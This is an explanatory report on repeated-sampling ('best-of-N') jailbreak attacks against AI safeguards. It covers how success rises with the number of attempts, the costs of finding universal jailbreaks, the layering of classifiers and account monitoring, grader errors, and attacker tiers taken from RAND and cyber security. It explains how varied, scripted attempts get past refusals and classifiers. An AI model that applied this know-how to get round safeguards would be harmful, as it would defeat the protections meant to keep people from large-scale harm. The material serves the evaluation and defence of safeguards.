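# Repeated-sampling attacks on AI safeguards and the ranking of misuse actors by resources

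## What is a repeated-sampling attack, and whom must safeguards stop?

In a repeated-sampling attack, someone makes the same harmful request to an AI model many times, in varied forms, until one attempt succeeds. The targets are mostly large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers protect these models with safeguards, which are any measures meant to stop people from using a model for harm. The safeguards hold on most attempts, but the attacker needs only one to succeed. Success therefore depends partly on the quality of the safeguards and partly on how many attempts the attacker has the resources to make, and attackers' resources differ enormously.

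### Buying attempts

A language model produces text in tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or single characters. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software then picks one, usually with some randomness. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Even at a temperature of zero, identical inputs may produce different outputs, according to the *Glossary* published by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. An attacker who is refused once therefore learns little about whether the next attempt will also be refused.

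For this reason, researchers count attempts when they test safeguards. They usually measure the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests in a test set that a model answers at least once within a given number of attempts. The rate rises with the number of attempts, so it means little unless that number is reported too. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, reviewed developers' own figures for prompt injection, a family of attacks that feed a model inputs designed to get around its safeguards. Success rates had fallen slightly over time, but sophisticated attackers given ten attempts still succeeded about half the time.

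Anyone with a short program and a payment card can make far more than ten tries. Developers sell access to their models through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send requests and collect answers without anyone typing, and they charge by the token. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, charges separate rates for the tokens in the request and the tokens in the answer. Its GPT-6 Astra model costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and the smaller GPT-6 Sol costs a fifth as much. The product page for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable generally available model for technical work, lists rates of $8 and $40.

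At Fable 5.2's rates, an attacker can afford thousands of failed attempts. A Claude token covers about 3.5 English characters, so a 500-token request is a long paragraph, and it costs 0.4 cents. A full answer of 1,000 tokens adds 4 cents, while a curt refusal of 50 tokens adds only 0.2 cents. Each failure therefore costs about 0.6 cents, and ten thousand cost $60. Current models often write out their reasoning before they answer, which can multiply the cost several times, but someone on an ordinary salary could still afford it.

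The attacker also has to recognise when an attack has succeeded. A program can easily separate refusals from answers, but telling a correct answer from a plausible wrong one may take expertise that the attacker lacks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that a model's compliance with harmful requests in its tests may not indicate risk, because compliance does not show that the information is accurate or that a novice could use it. An attack success rate therefore measures how often safeguards fail without showing how often harm follows.

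### What stands in the way

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer whose layers of defence are fairly typical. (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.) The first layer is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, scan requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. The developer also monitors each account across many requests. It suspends and then bans users who repeatedly make suspicious requests, and in the worst cases a human reviewer reports them to the authorities. Identity checks make it harder for banned users to return under another name. The developer also pays outsiders who report ways to get past the safeguards, and retrains the model and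 its classifiers on these reports every 24 hours.

Companies now do much the same, with more emphasis on limiting access. When Anthropic's classifiers flag a question to Fable 5.2 about biology or cybersecurity, the system often passes it to a less capable model. By default, Anthropic keeps users' data for 30 days for safety monitoring. Security teams and life scientists whose legitimate work suffers can apply for trusted access, which adjusts the safeguards for those who pass vetting.

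Developers stack these layers, a strategy they call defence in depth, because each one lets some harmful attempts through. Suppose, using invented figures, that refusal training and a classifier each miss one harmful attempt in a hundred, and that they fail independently. Together they let through one in ten thousand, which is excellent protection against a person typing by hand. But a script could make ten thousand attempts for roughly $60 in refusals at the rates above, provided that nobody notices an account making that many harmful requests. Real layers may well fail together, since wording that misleads the model can also mislead the classifier. Account monitoring can catch the repetition, which refusal training and most classifiers miss because they assess only the current exchange.

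Tightening classifiers to stop more harmful requests also makes them block more benign ones. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company already sets its classifiers to block some requests it knows are likely benign, so that a request has to look very clearly safe to pass. It widened this margin for Fable 5 and accepted that more legitimate users would meet refusals. Each further step hurts the developer's relationship with its customers, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model impervious to attack.

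Most of these layers work only when the developer runs the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can run it on their own machines. Users can then switch off external classifiers, and the UK AI Security Institute reports that basic techniques also cheaply remove the refusals trained into the model. An attacker who can get what they need from an open-weight model has no reason to pay for ten thousand attempts on a guarded one.

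### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should have prevented. Its value to an attacker depends on how much it unlocks. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which unlock only the margin of probably harmless requests that safeguards block, from narrow harmful ones, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful requests.

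Definitions of a "universal" jailbreak vary in strictness. Clymer and colleagues define it as a procedure, automatic or trivially easy to carry out, that turns any question into an input that gets the answer an unguarded model would have given. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research non-profit FAR.AI, requires only that the jailbreak succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as biology or cyber attacks. A looser definition makes universal jailbreaks easier to find, so the same model looks less secure.

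An attacker who relies on luck has to spend part of their budget on repeated attempts for each new question, and a serious project may involve hundreds of questions. An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak only has to fund the search once, and can then ask questions at the ordinary price until the developer finds and fixes the vulnerability. The attacker can also share or sell the jailbreak. Attackers can use repeated attempts either to extract a single answer or to search for a universal jailbreak.

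### Who attacks, and what they gain

Nearly any safeguard can be broken by someone, so it is more useful to ask whether it holds against a specific threat model, which describes who attacks, with what resources, by what route, and to what end. In *The PPOu Framework*, a scheme for judging how likely people are to misuse an AI system, Goldstein and Sastry (2024) argue for including the attacker because the likelihood of misuse depends on people's skills, resources and intentions as well as on the model, though these are hard to find out.

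The safety case by Clymer and colleagues specifies all four parts. The attacker is a novice, an individual with little or no relevant experience. The resources are less than $30,000 and whatever time the person is willing to give. The route is one specified path to harm, on which the novice questions a guarded AI assistant over more than two weeks, and the goal is large-scale harm. If any part changes, the verdict on a safeguard may change too. For example, fixing a vulnerability within a month may be soon enough if the attack takes a novice half a year, but too late if it takes an afternoon.

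A threat model also specifies what an attacker could do without the AI model's help. Uplift is the help that the AI model gives beyond that baseline. For example, phishing is the use of deceptive messages to trick people into revealing passwords. Suppose a criminal wants one convincing email that seems to come from a bank, and a model with safeguards writes it after two hundred refusals. The safeguard has failed, but the uplift is close to nil, because the criminal probably has a genuine email from the bank to copy and free software can correct the grammar. Now suppose the criminal wants ten thousand emails, each tailored to its recipient. The uplift may then be large, because a criminal working alone could not have written them. The same emails would give less uplift to a gang that already employs writers.

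Goldstein and Sastry accordingly list several baselines for cyber attacks, including specialised software that finds flaws automatically, a single person with such software, and a large team. They also show why a baseline is needed. In a 2023 exercise, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got chatbots to suggest potential pandemic pathogens, which alarmed policymakers. But the exercise did not compare chatbots with a search engine, so it could not show that the chatbots had added anything. In a later study by the UK AI Security Institute, the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus were 4.7 times as high for non-experts with leading models as for non-experts with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This is evidence that the models help novices with planning, but it does not show how much they would help a trained virologist.

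Clymer and colleagues put the idea into a formula. Uplift is the risk with the guarded assistant available minus the risk without it:

U = R(with assistant) − R(without assistant)

Each risk has the same form:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attacks attempted per year, *D* is the expected damage from a successful one, *p(t)* is the chance that an attack succeeds if the attacker puts in time *t*, and *f(t)* is the distribution of the time attackers are willing to put in. An assistant raises *p(t)*, and safeguards lower it again.

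### From a skill barrier to a price

In the formula, safeguards work by delaying the attacker. If an unguarded assistant would give a novice a one-in-ten chance of success after four weeks, and getting round the safeguards takes six more, the novice reaches that chance only after ten weeks, by which point many novices will have given up. To estimate the delay, the developer hires a red team, people who attack the system on the developer's behalf, and records how long they need. The red team should be more competent than the novices it stands in for, so that its times are more likely to underestimate the delay than overestimate it.

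This is a careful version of a common assumption in writing on safeguards, that skilled people can get past them with effort and others mostly cannot. The UK AI Security Institute relies on a similar idea when it measures progress by the time a jailbreak takes. Its testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they had examined, but the expert time required rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two models released six months apart, and they expected a novice to need far longer. If the assumption is right, even an imperfect safeguard prevents a good deal of misuse, because few people have the skill to break it.

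Repeated sampling makes the effort an attack takes a less reliable sign of the skill it requires. Seven hours of expert work is an obstacle to anyone who is not an expert, but ten thousand attempts by a script are an obstacle only to someone who cannot pay for them. Anthropic's proposed scale for rating jailbreaks groups skill with retries, giving a low score for ease of use where a jailbreak needs "a great deal of skilled prompting and many retries". This grouping makes sense if a person does the retrying, but if a program does it, the retries only add to the attack's monetary cost.

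Some testers have begun to measure the resources an attack takes. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) plots an attacker's success against the computing power used. Researchers at FAR.AI built a toolkit that automatically recombines known elements of jailbreaks, ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models, and calculated what an attacker with the same toolkit would spend to find a universal jailbreak. The cost for Grok 4.5 was $58 across all the domains tested and $24 for cyber attacks alone. For Gemini 3.1 Pro it was less than $300. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and they estimate that finding one in this way, if one exists, would cost more than $14,000.

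These figures suggest that money can replace much of the skill, and that once somebody has automated the search, the next attacker need not repeat the work. Clymer and colleagues partly anticipate this, since their hypothetical developer buys jailbreaks on the black market whenever the price drops below what a novice might conceivably spend. Skill still matters, because skilled people built the toolkit and a novice would have to build, find or buy something like it. FAR.AI assumes a low-effort attacker for its headline numbers and reports that, for some models, real expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold. It also warns that its dollar figures measure how hard a jailbreak is to find, not its market price.

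The novice in their safety case may have almost $30,000, about twice the $14,000 that FAR.AI gives as the minimum cost of finding a jailbreak for the two strongest models it tested. The true cost could be far higher, and the novice may be unable to run the search or may repeatedly lose accounts during it. Still, on these numbers, money alone does not clearly rule out even a lone amateur with savings. How much protection the cost provides depends on the attacker's budget. A teenager with a grudge is unlikely to have $14,000 to spend on the search, but an intelligence service could easily afford it.

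## Why does success rise with the number of attempts?

Suppose a model answers a certain harmful request with probability *p* each time someone makes it, and that no attempt influences any other. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *N* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

P(success within N attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

A safeguard that fails on average once in a thousand attempts has *p* = 0.001. If that rate stays the same from the first attempt to the last, the attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, 63% in 1,000 and more than 99.9% in 10,000.

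When *p* is small, the formula is very close to 1 − e^(−pN), so the chance of success depends only on the product of *p* and *N*. If a developer makes the safeguard ten times as reliable, the attacker needs ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. For a 95% chance, the attacker needs about 3/*p* attempts, or 3,000 in this example.

More attempts raise the chance of success toward 100% only if *p* is above zero. If the model lacks the information, for instance, no number of attempts will produce it. Testing cannot easily distinguish an impossible request from a very hard one. A tester who fails 1,000 times in a row can rule out, with 95% confidence, only values of *p* above roughly 0.003, so an attacker who can make a million attempts may still succeed.

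### Requests of unequal difficulty

An attack success rate covers a whole set of requests, and models refuse some of them far more reliably than others, so the average of *p* poorly predicts the success rate after many attempts. If half the requests have *p* = 0.1 and the other half have *p* = 0.0001, the average is about 0.05. If every request had that average value, 100 attempts would succeed on more than 99% of them. With the mixed values, 100 attempts succeed on nearly all the easy requests and 1% of the hard ones, or about 50% of the whole set. After 10,000 attempts, the total is still only 82%.

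Real test sets contain a whole range of difficulties, so the calculation needs a distribution for *p*. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use the Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to

p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1)

where α and β are positive numbers that set the shape. A small α means that many requests lie close to *p* = 0, where the model almost never answers.

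The share of requests still unanswered after *N* attempts is the average of (1 − *p*)^*N* over this distribution. Multiplying the density by (1 − *p*)^*N* merely raises the second exponent from β − 1 to β + *N* − 1, so the integral keeps its Beta form and has an exact solution:

unanswered share = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N) / Γ(α + β + N)]

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that are not whole. As *N* grows, the second bracket approaches N^(−α), which leaves

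unanswered share ≈ C × N^(−α), where C = Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)

The unanswered share follows a power law, so every tenfold increase in attempts divides it by the same factor, 10^α. This happens because the requests that remain after *N* attempts are mostly those with *p* below about 1/*N*. Near zero, the Beta distribution puts a share of requests proportional to (1/*N*)^α below that threshold.

Feng and colleagues use α = 0.4 and β = 4 in a simulation. With those values the model answers 9% of requests on the first attempt. The unanswered share is 26% after 100 attempts, 11% after 1,000 and 4% after 10,000, falling by a factor of about 2.5 at each step. A larger α makes the share fall faster. (Feng and colleagues describe this the other way round in one passage, but their own formulas give the direction stated here.)

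The power law comes from averaging across requests. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines 159 harmful requests and finds that the chance of continued failure on each one falls exponentially with the number of attempts, as the single-request formula predicts. The average follows a power law only if enough requests have success rates very close to zero. Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, lacked enough of these very hard requests, and its average did not follow a power law.

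### The 2024 measurements

The best-known data come from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, December 2024), which used 159 requests from HarmBench, a public test set of harmful requests. For each request, a program sent varied versions to a model until an automated grader flagged a harmful answer or the program reached 10,000 attempts. The researchers then checked every flagged answer by hand. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered one of the 159 requests (0.6%) when each was sent once in plain wording.

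| Attempts per request | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 41% | 49% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 74% | 30% |
| 10,000 | 78% | 89% | 50% |

Newer models have long since replaced all three, so the levels are now history. The regularity of the rise has had more influence. Hughes and colleagues fitted the attack success rate (ASR) with the formula

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

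The left side is zero when every request succeeds and grows as success becomes rarer. If the formula holds, the data form a downward-sloping straight line on logarithmic axes, and *b* is the steepness of that line.

Feng and colleagues show that this formula agrees with the Beta result when the success rate is close to 100%, because −log(ASR) is then almost equal to the unanswered share. At lower success rates the two formulas differ. In the Claude data, −log(ASR) fell by a factor of 1.90 from 100 to 1,000 attempts and by 1.88 from 1,000 to 10,000, which is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot. The unanswered share fell by factors of 1.58 and 1.69 over the same intervals, so its decline was speeding up. Whether these data follow a power law therefore depends partly on which quantity is plotted.

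The formula forecast fairly well over a short range. Hughes and colleagues fitted it to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the success rate after about ten times as many (7,200 for image and audio requests). The mean error was 4.6 percentage points. For models with high final success rates, the forecasts were consistently too low, partly because the procedure assumed that requests that had not yet succeeded never would. Giving those requests small probabilities of success instead reduced the error for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on text from 3.3 points to 0.9, but made the forecast for Claude on image requests 32 points too high. The forecast depends heavily on the success rates assumed for requests that have never succeeded, which nobody can observe.

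Hughes and colleagues also reported that 100 attempts against GPT-4o cost only $9. This appears to be the total for all 159 requests, or about 5 cents per request. The exact figure in their cost appendix is $8.66, which covers both the target model and the GPT-4o grader, but it may be too low. With one exception, the costs in the appendix rise in strict proportion to the number of attempts, reaching $866 at 10,000. Real spending would have risen more slowly, because the program stopped working on a request once it had succeeded. If the full run cost $866, the success rates suggest that the first 100 attempts cost nearer $30.

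### The 2026 dispute over the curve

Running 10,000 attempts on every request is slow and expensive, so developers would like to forecast the result from a small sample. Feng and colleagues built a method for this, called SABER. They make 100 attempts per request, estimate α from the pattern of successes, and extend the curve from the last measured point:

ASR(N) = 1 − [1 − ASR(n)] × (n/N)^α

Here *n* is the number of attempts already made and *N* is the number to forecast. They tested SABER on the HarmBench requests in all twelve combinations of three kinds of attack, two target models and two graders. Its forecasts for 1,000 attempts were off by 1.66 points on average. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate into the single-request formula, was off by 12.04 points because it assigns no chance of success to a request that had no successes in 100 attempts. In the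 worst case, SABER predicted 82.5% when the true figure was 88.6%.

A forecast from 100 attempts to 1,000 is useful to a developer, but an attacker may go much further. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that the power law can give way to something faster. In their formula the unanswered share falls as

C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN)

μ depends on the safest request in the population. If some requests are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, μ is zero and only the power law remains. If the safest request still has some minimum chance of failure, μ is positive, and the exponential factor dominates once *N* passes roughly 1/μ. Halder and colleagues found this crossover when they combined repeated sampling with a strong attack on a small model, Llama-3.2-3B. For a stronger model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, the curve stayed close to a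 power law even under attack.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both accounts. Biroli's model, borrowed from the physics of glassy materials, implies that the logarithm of *p* roughly follows a bell curve. This distribution contains fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution, so the exponent keeps rising as attempts accumulate, and no single power law fits. In Biroli's measurements, the exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 at 100 to 1,000 attempts, with no sign of levelling off.

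Biroli attributes the exponential crossover to the size of the test set. Any finite set has a hardest request. Once the others have succeeded, the curve reflects only the chance that this request keeps failing, which falls exponentially by the formula at the start of this section. To check this, Biroli drew random subsets from a set of 400 requests. The curves for smaller subsets turned exponential earlier, which would be hard to explain if the crossover were a property of the model.

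The argument about test sets is arithmetically correct. It also applies to the power law, since an average over 159 requests that can all be broken must eventually become exponential. But it does not prove Halder and colleagues wrong about strong attacks. A strong attack might really leave no request close to perfectly safe, and testing a few hundred requests cannot show whether harder ones exist outside the set.

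Biroli has the better evidence on forecasting so far. Using data from at most 100 variations of each request, Biroli predicted the share of requests that would remain unanswered after up to 10,000 variations. On two small Qwen models, these predictions were within a factor of about 1.2, while the Beta method was off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9. However, Biroli tested only open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, which are very small by current standards. Most of the tests also varied requests in a way that requires access to the model's parameters, which customers of a commercial API do not have.

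*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* proposes another curve, a saturating exponential, in which success rises quickly with the attacker's computing power and then levels off. A developer who fits a power law to a small test will underestimate a persistent attacker if the exponent keeps rising, and will eventually overestimate one if success levels off below 100%. No data support any of these curves beyond 10,000 attempts per request. Within that range, forecasts over a tenfold increase in attempts have usually been accurate to within a few percentage points, but a forecast for a million attempts would be little more than a guess.

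### Are the attempts independent?

All these formulas assume that attempts on the same request are independent. This is reasonable when a program draws a new random variation for each attempt and the model and its safeguards stay the same. The assumption fails when an attacker keeps reusing one variation, because some variations work much better than others. When Hughes and colleagues resent text prompts that had already succeeded once, the model gave a harmful answer about 30% of the time on average, far above the rate for a new variation. By the same logic, a prompt that fails is likely to fail again. Biroli found that repeating one variation helps as much as trying new ones at first, but that further repeats help less.

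Varying the request therefore makes repeated attempts much more successful. After 500 attempts on text requests, Hughes and colleagues had 3.5 to 22 times as many successes with varied requests as with unchanged ones, depending on the model. When they left requests unchanged and set the temperature to zero, repeating them produced almost no additional successes on most models.

*The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, 2026) reports that measured success can fall by as much as 30 percentage points when a prompt has to work on more than one attempt. One success may therefore be worth less than it seems, because although an attacker who wants a single answer needs the prompt to work only once, a universal jailbreak has to work on request after request.

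Outside the laboratory, *p* also changes during an attack. Attackers raise it by learning from the replies they get, while developers lower it or stop the attempts by retraining classifiers and banning accounts. The curves leave out both the attacker's learning and the developer's response.

### Unequal budgets

Published success rates are often based on very different numbers of attempts, and this can change which attack looks strongest. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven attacks using the same number of calls to the target model. With five calls per request against Llama 3.1 8B, repeated sampling succeeded on 43.5% of requests, and an attack that uses a second AI model to refine its prompts succeeded on 60.5%. With 100 calls, the rates were 96.0% for repeated sampling and 91.5% for the other attack, so the five-call ranking is wrong for an attacker willing to make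 100 calls.

Counting calls is a fair way to measure use of the target model, but it leaves out other resources. The elaborate attack also calls a second model, which repeated sampling doesn't need. He and colleagues count those extra calls separately, because no single conversion between the two kinds of call would suit every attacker. Neither count includes the price of long answers or the labour of preparing an attack by hand.

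### Lenient grading

Researchers rely on automated graders when there are too many answers to read by hand, and each additional attempt gives a grader another chance to make a mistake. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the same formula that describes the attacker's chance of success. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers as harmful, and its errors are independent, 50 attempts will produce at least one false success on 39.5% of requests. After 100 attempts the figure is 63%, so a safeguard that never fails would appear to fail on most requests.

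An experiment of their own shows how large the effect can be. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, and collected 100 answers to each without changing the wording. The success rate depended on who or what did the grading:

| Grading method | Requests with at least one success |
|---|---|
| Check for the absence of refusal phrases | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
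| Language model scoring specificity and persuasiveness | 50% |
| Informal reading by a researcher | about 42% |

Some of the answers behind the apparent 100% success rate were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request. Even by the stricter figures, repetition alone raised success to roughly half, since the same model had scored 0% under all three automated methods when it gave a single answer per request. The exact level is uncertain because Nguyen and colleagues had not validated the language-model grader, and the human reading followed no written criteria.

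Biroli's human audit of 500 answers found similar problems with automated grading. One automated grader flagged 4.4% of a model's answers as unsafe and another flagged 0.3%. Human reviewers confirmed only 14% of the first grader's flags and 79% of the second's. The audit also found that about 3% of the answers both graders had passed were harmful (confidence interval 1% to 9%). Since the two graders passed the great majority of answers, they may well have missed more harmful answers than they caught. Biroli's curves keep their general shape under either grader, but their level changes, and a developer needs the level to say how many attempts a safeguard withstands.

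Hughes and colleagues avoided most of this error by checking flagged answers by hand, but their procedure introduced a smaller error in the opposite direction. The program stopped as soon as the grader flagged an answer, so if a human later overruled the grader, the request counted as a failure even though further attempts might have succeeded. They think this explains why some of their curves flatten near the end. Their standard for success was generous, since an answer counted if it gave relevant information, even if incomplete.

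### Current models behind classifiers

Most of this evidence concerns models protected mainly by refusal training. Hughes and colleagues switched off Gemini's optional safety filter, reasoning that an attacker would do the same. Today's leading models also have classifiers that customers cannot switch off, and these could change the curve of success against attempts in more than one way.

If a classifier blocks a random 99 of every 100 harmful answers that the model would otherwise give, *p* is divided by 100 and the attacker needs a hundred times as many attempts. On a logarithmic axis, the curve moves to the right and keeps its shape. A classifier may instead recognise a certain kind of harmful answer however the attacker words the request. Then *p* is zero for requests that need such an answer, and success levels off below 100% however many attempts the attacker makes. Real classifiers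 probably do some of each.

Only a long series of attempts against a deployed system could show which effect dominates, and none of these studies publishes a curve of success against attempts for a current model behind its production classifiers. Hughes and colleagues came closest by testing Cygnet, a commercial system that combined a small model with several defences, some of them undisclosed. With up to 6,000 attempts per request, their standard attack succeeded on 5% of requests. After they tuned the attack to the system, it succeeded on 67%, so low success against a layered defence may reflect a poorly suited attack. In nine out of ten of the answers flagged as harmful, however, the safeguard cut the model off after it had already given some harmful information, so the 67% depends on counting partial answers.

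He and colleagues tested more recent models at a single small budget of 20 calls for each of 100 requests, and counted only answers that received the grader's top score. Repeated sampling succeeded on 7% of requests with GPT-5, 2% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. These rates are far below those of 2024, but the strict grading and small budget account for an unknown part of the difference. He and colleagues also set the temperature to zero, which had lowered success by between 0.7 and 27.7 percentage points in the text tests by Hughes and colleagues. With only 100 requests, a measured rate of 2% is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 7%. The low rates also don't show that the models resist other attacks. The elaborate attack that did worse than repeated sampling on Llama succeeded on 50% of requests with GPT-5 in the same 20 calls.

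All three models are older than Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. For models closer to those two, the best public evidence is FAR.AI's unsuccessful search for a universal jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. That search supports a minimum cost for one method of attack, but because it had no successes, it cannot show how the success rate changes with the number of attempts.

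## How do cyber threat analysts rank attackers?

How many attempts a safeguard must withstand depends on who is attacking, and a developer cannot prepare for every possible attacker individually. Cyber security analysts have long had the same problem, so they sort attackers into actor tiers, which group attackers with similar money, skill, staff and time. A defender chooses the strongest tier it needs to withstand, works out what attackers in that tier can do, and builds to that level. It accepts that stronger attackers may get through, because stopping a foreign intelligence service costs far more than stopping a hobbyist.

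The tier a defender should plan for depends on what it has to protect. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical national infrastructure in the year to May 2026. It believes about 75% of them had links to states, according to *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the think tank RUSI's summary of a lecture by the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne. An electricity company therefore has to plan for states, while a small shop can reasonably plan for criminals who attack the easiest targets.

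### RAND's five tiers

In AI security, the standard reference is *Securing AI Model Weights*, from the American research organisation RAND (2024). It concerns thieves who want to copy a model's weights, which are its learned parameters. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and defined five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. Each definition sets an upper limit on what an operation can draw on:

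| Tier | Staff | Time | Budget | Existing resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | $1,000 | None |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal cyber infrastructure |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major cyberattack infrastructure |
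| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, including human intelligence | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources such as legal cover |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades |

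OC3 also includes insiders, such as a disgruntled senior researcher. An insider has far less money and expertise than a criminal syndicate but starts with access to sensitive systems. RAND groups the two because defending against either takes a similar investment.

The tiers classify operations rather than people, so an experienced hacker who launches the same attack at thousands of random targets is running an OC1 operation. Each of the leading states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but gives OC5 resources to only a handful of top priorities.

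RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, match the five tiers. A system at SL1 can likely thwart OC1 operations, and the same pattern holds up to SL4. RAND is less confident about SL5 systems, which "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" OC5 operations.

To decide which protections each level needs, RAND's researchers listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. With the experts' help, they scored how feasible each method was for each tier, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Protection against a method is first required at the lowest level where the method scored above 1 for the matching tier. Eight methods scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5, so only defenders worried about states need protection against them.

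RAND reused the tiers in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), which applies them to the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. These are harder to guard than weights because a researcher can reveal them in conversation. The recommended measures quickly become more burdensome at higher levels. Level 1 consists mostly of ordinary precautions such as multifactor authentication and disk encryption. At level 3, the company monitors its own staff for insider threats and bans personal devices from AI research. Level 4 adds electromagnetically shielded rooms and strict rules on international travel, and level 5 includes living quarters on site. A company may choose different levels for different secrets, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its algorithms.

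The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted also judged several methods feasible for every tier, including OC1. These methods exploit weaknesses such as exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and former employees. They succeed mainly because the defender has made a mistake, so an attacker needs little skill to use them.

### Applying the tiers to safeguards

RAND designed the tiers for theft, and its 2024 report explicitly excludes misuse of a model through its normal interface. Someone who wants to jailbreak a chatbot doesn't need to break into the developer's network, because an ordinary account provides access to the model. Much of the expertise in RAND's definitions is therefore irrelevant to a repeated-sampling attack, but the budgets still matter.

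RAND also combines money, skill, staff and infrastructure into a single scale, on which each tier has all the capacities of the tiers below it. Real attackers may not fit this scale. For example, the novice in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues has an amateur's skill but nearly three times the OC2 budget. A developer who classed this novice as OC1 would underestimate the budget by a factor of almost 30, which would matter for an attack that consists mainly of buying attempts. RAND acknowledges that the scale is a simplification, and advises readers to pick the tier that fits best and adjust their defences where the attacker differs from it.

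### How reliable are the tiers?

RAND's experts agreed much more about what OC1 to OC3 attackers can do than about OC4 and OC5. One likely reason is that the strongest attackers leave little public evidence. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted experts for the 2026 report and again found broad agreement on the two lowest security levels. At higher levels, some people from conventional cyber security doubted that soundproofing and shielded facilities were worth the cost, while most of those from intelligence considered them essential.

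Budgets are also harder to compare at the top of the ranking. Analysts often estimate an attack's difficulty from its price. RAND's example is $500,000 to buy or develop a way of taking over the Chrome browser remotely. But a state that already owns such a tool can reuse it, so each further operation costs much less. A state operation with a $10 million budget can therefore do far more than a criminal gang with the same sum. Money alone would not put the gang in OC4, because it would still lack legal cover and the power to intercept a country's communications.

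RAND does not specify in its definitions whether the budget includes wages. At OC4, $10 million is $100,000 per person for a year. Salaries alone might use that up, leaving little for other purchases, including attempts against an AI model.

Another limitation of the feasibility scores is that each one describes a single operation. RAND warns that the chance of at least one success is higher if many operations are likely. The same problem arises with repeated sampling. Suppose each OC4 operation against a certain company has a 2% chance of success and the operations are independent. The probability that at least one of a hundred operations succeeds is then 87%. A defence that is adequate against one operation from a tier may therefore be inadequate against the combined operations of everyone in that tier.

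### Two government schemes

An older American scheme ranks attackers by what they can do with vulnerabilities, the flaws that let someone break into a system. In the Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), a task force advising the US Department of Defense described six tiers in three pairs:

- Attackers in Tiers I and II exploit vulnerabilities that are already known.
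- Attackers in Tiers III and IV can also discover new ones.
- Attackers in Tiers V and VI can create vulnerabilities, for instance by tampering with equipment before it reaches the target.

Soviet intelligence was an early example of an attacker in the highest tiers. Between 1976 and 1984, sixteen modified IBM typewriters were installed in American diplomatic buildings in Moscow and Leningrad, where they transmitted nearly every keystroke to a Soviet listening post. The United States learned of them only through a tip from another intelligence service.

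The task force thought that good defences could stop Tiers I and II. Against Tiers III and IV, the military would also need plans to limit the damage from successful attacks. Full defence against Tiers V and VI was impossible, so the task force relied partly on deterrence. It also proposed giving the strongest protection to only part of the armed forces, such as 20 aircraft out of a fleet of hundreds, because protecting everything would cost too much.

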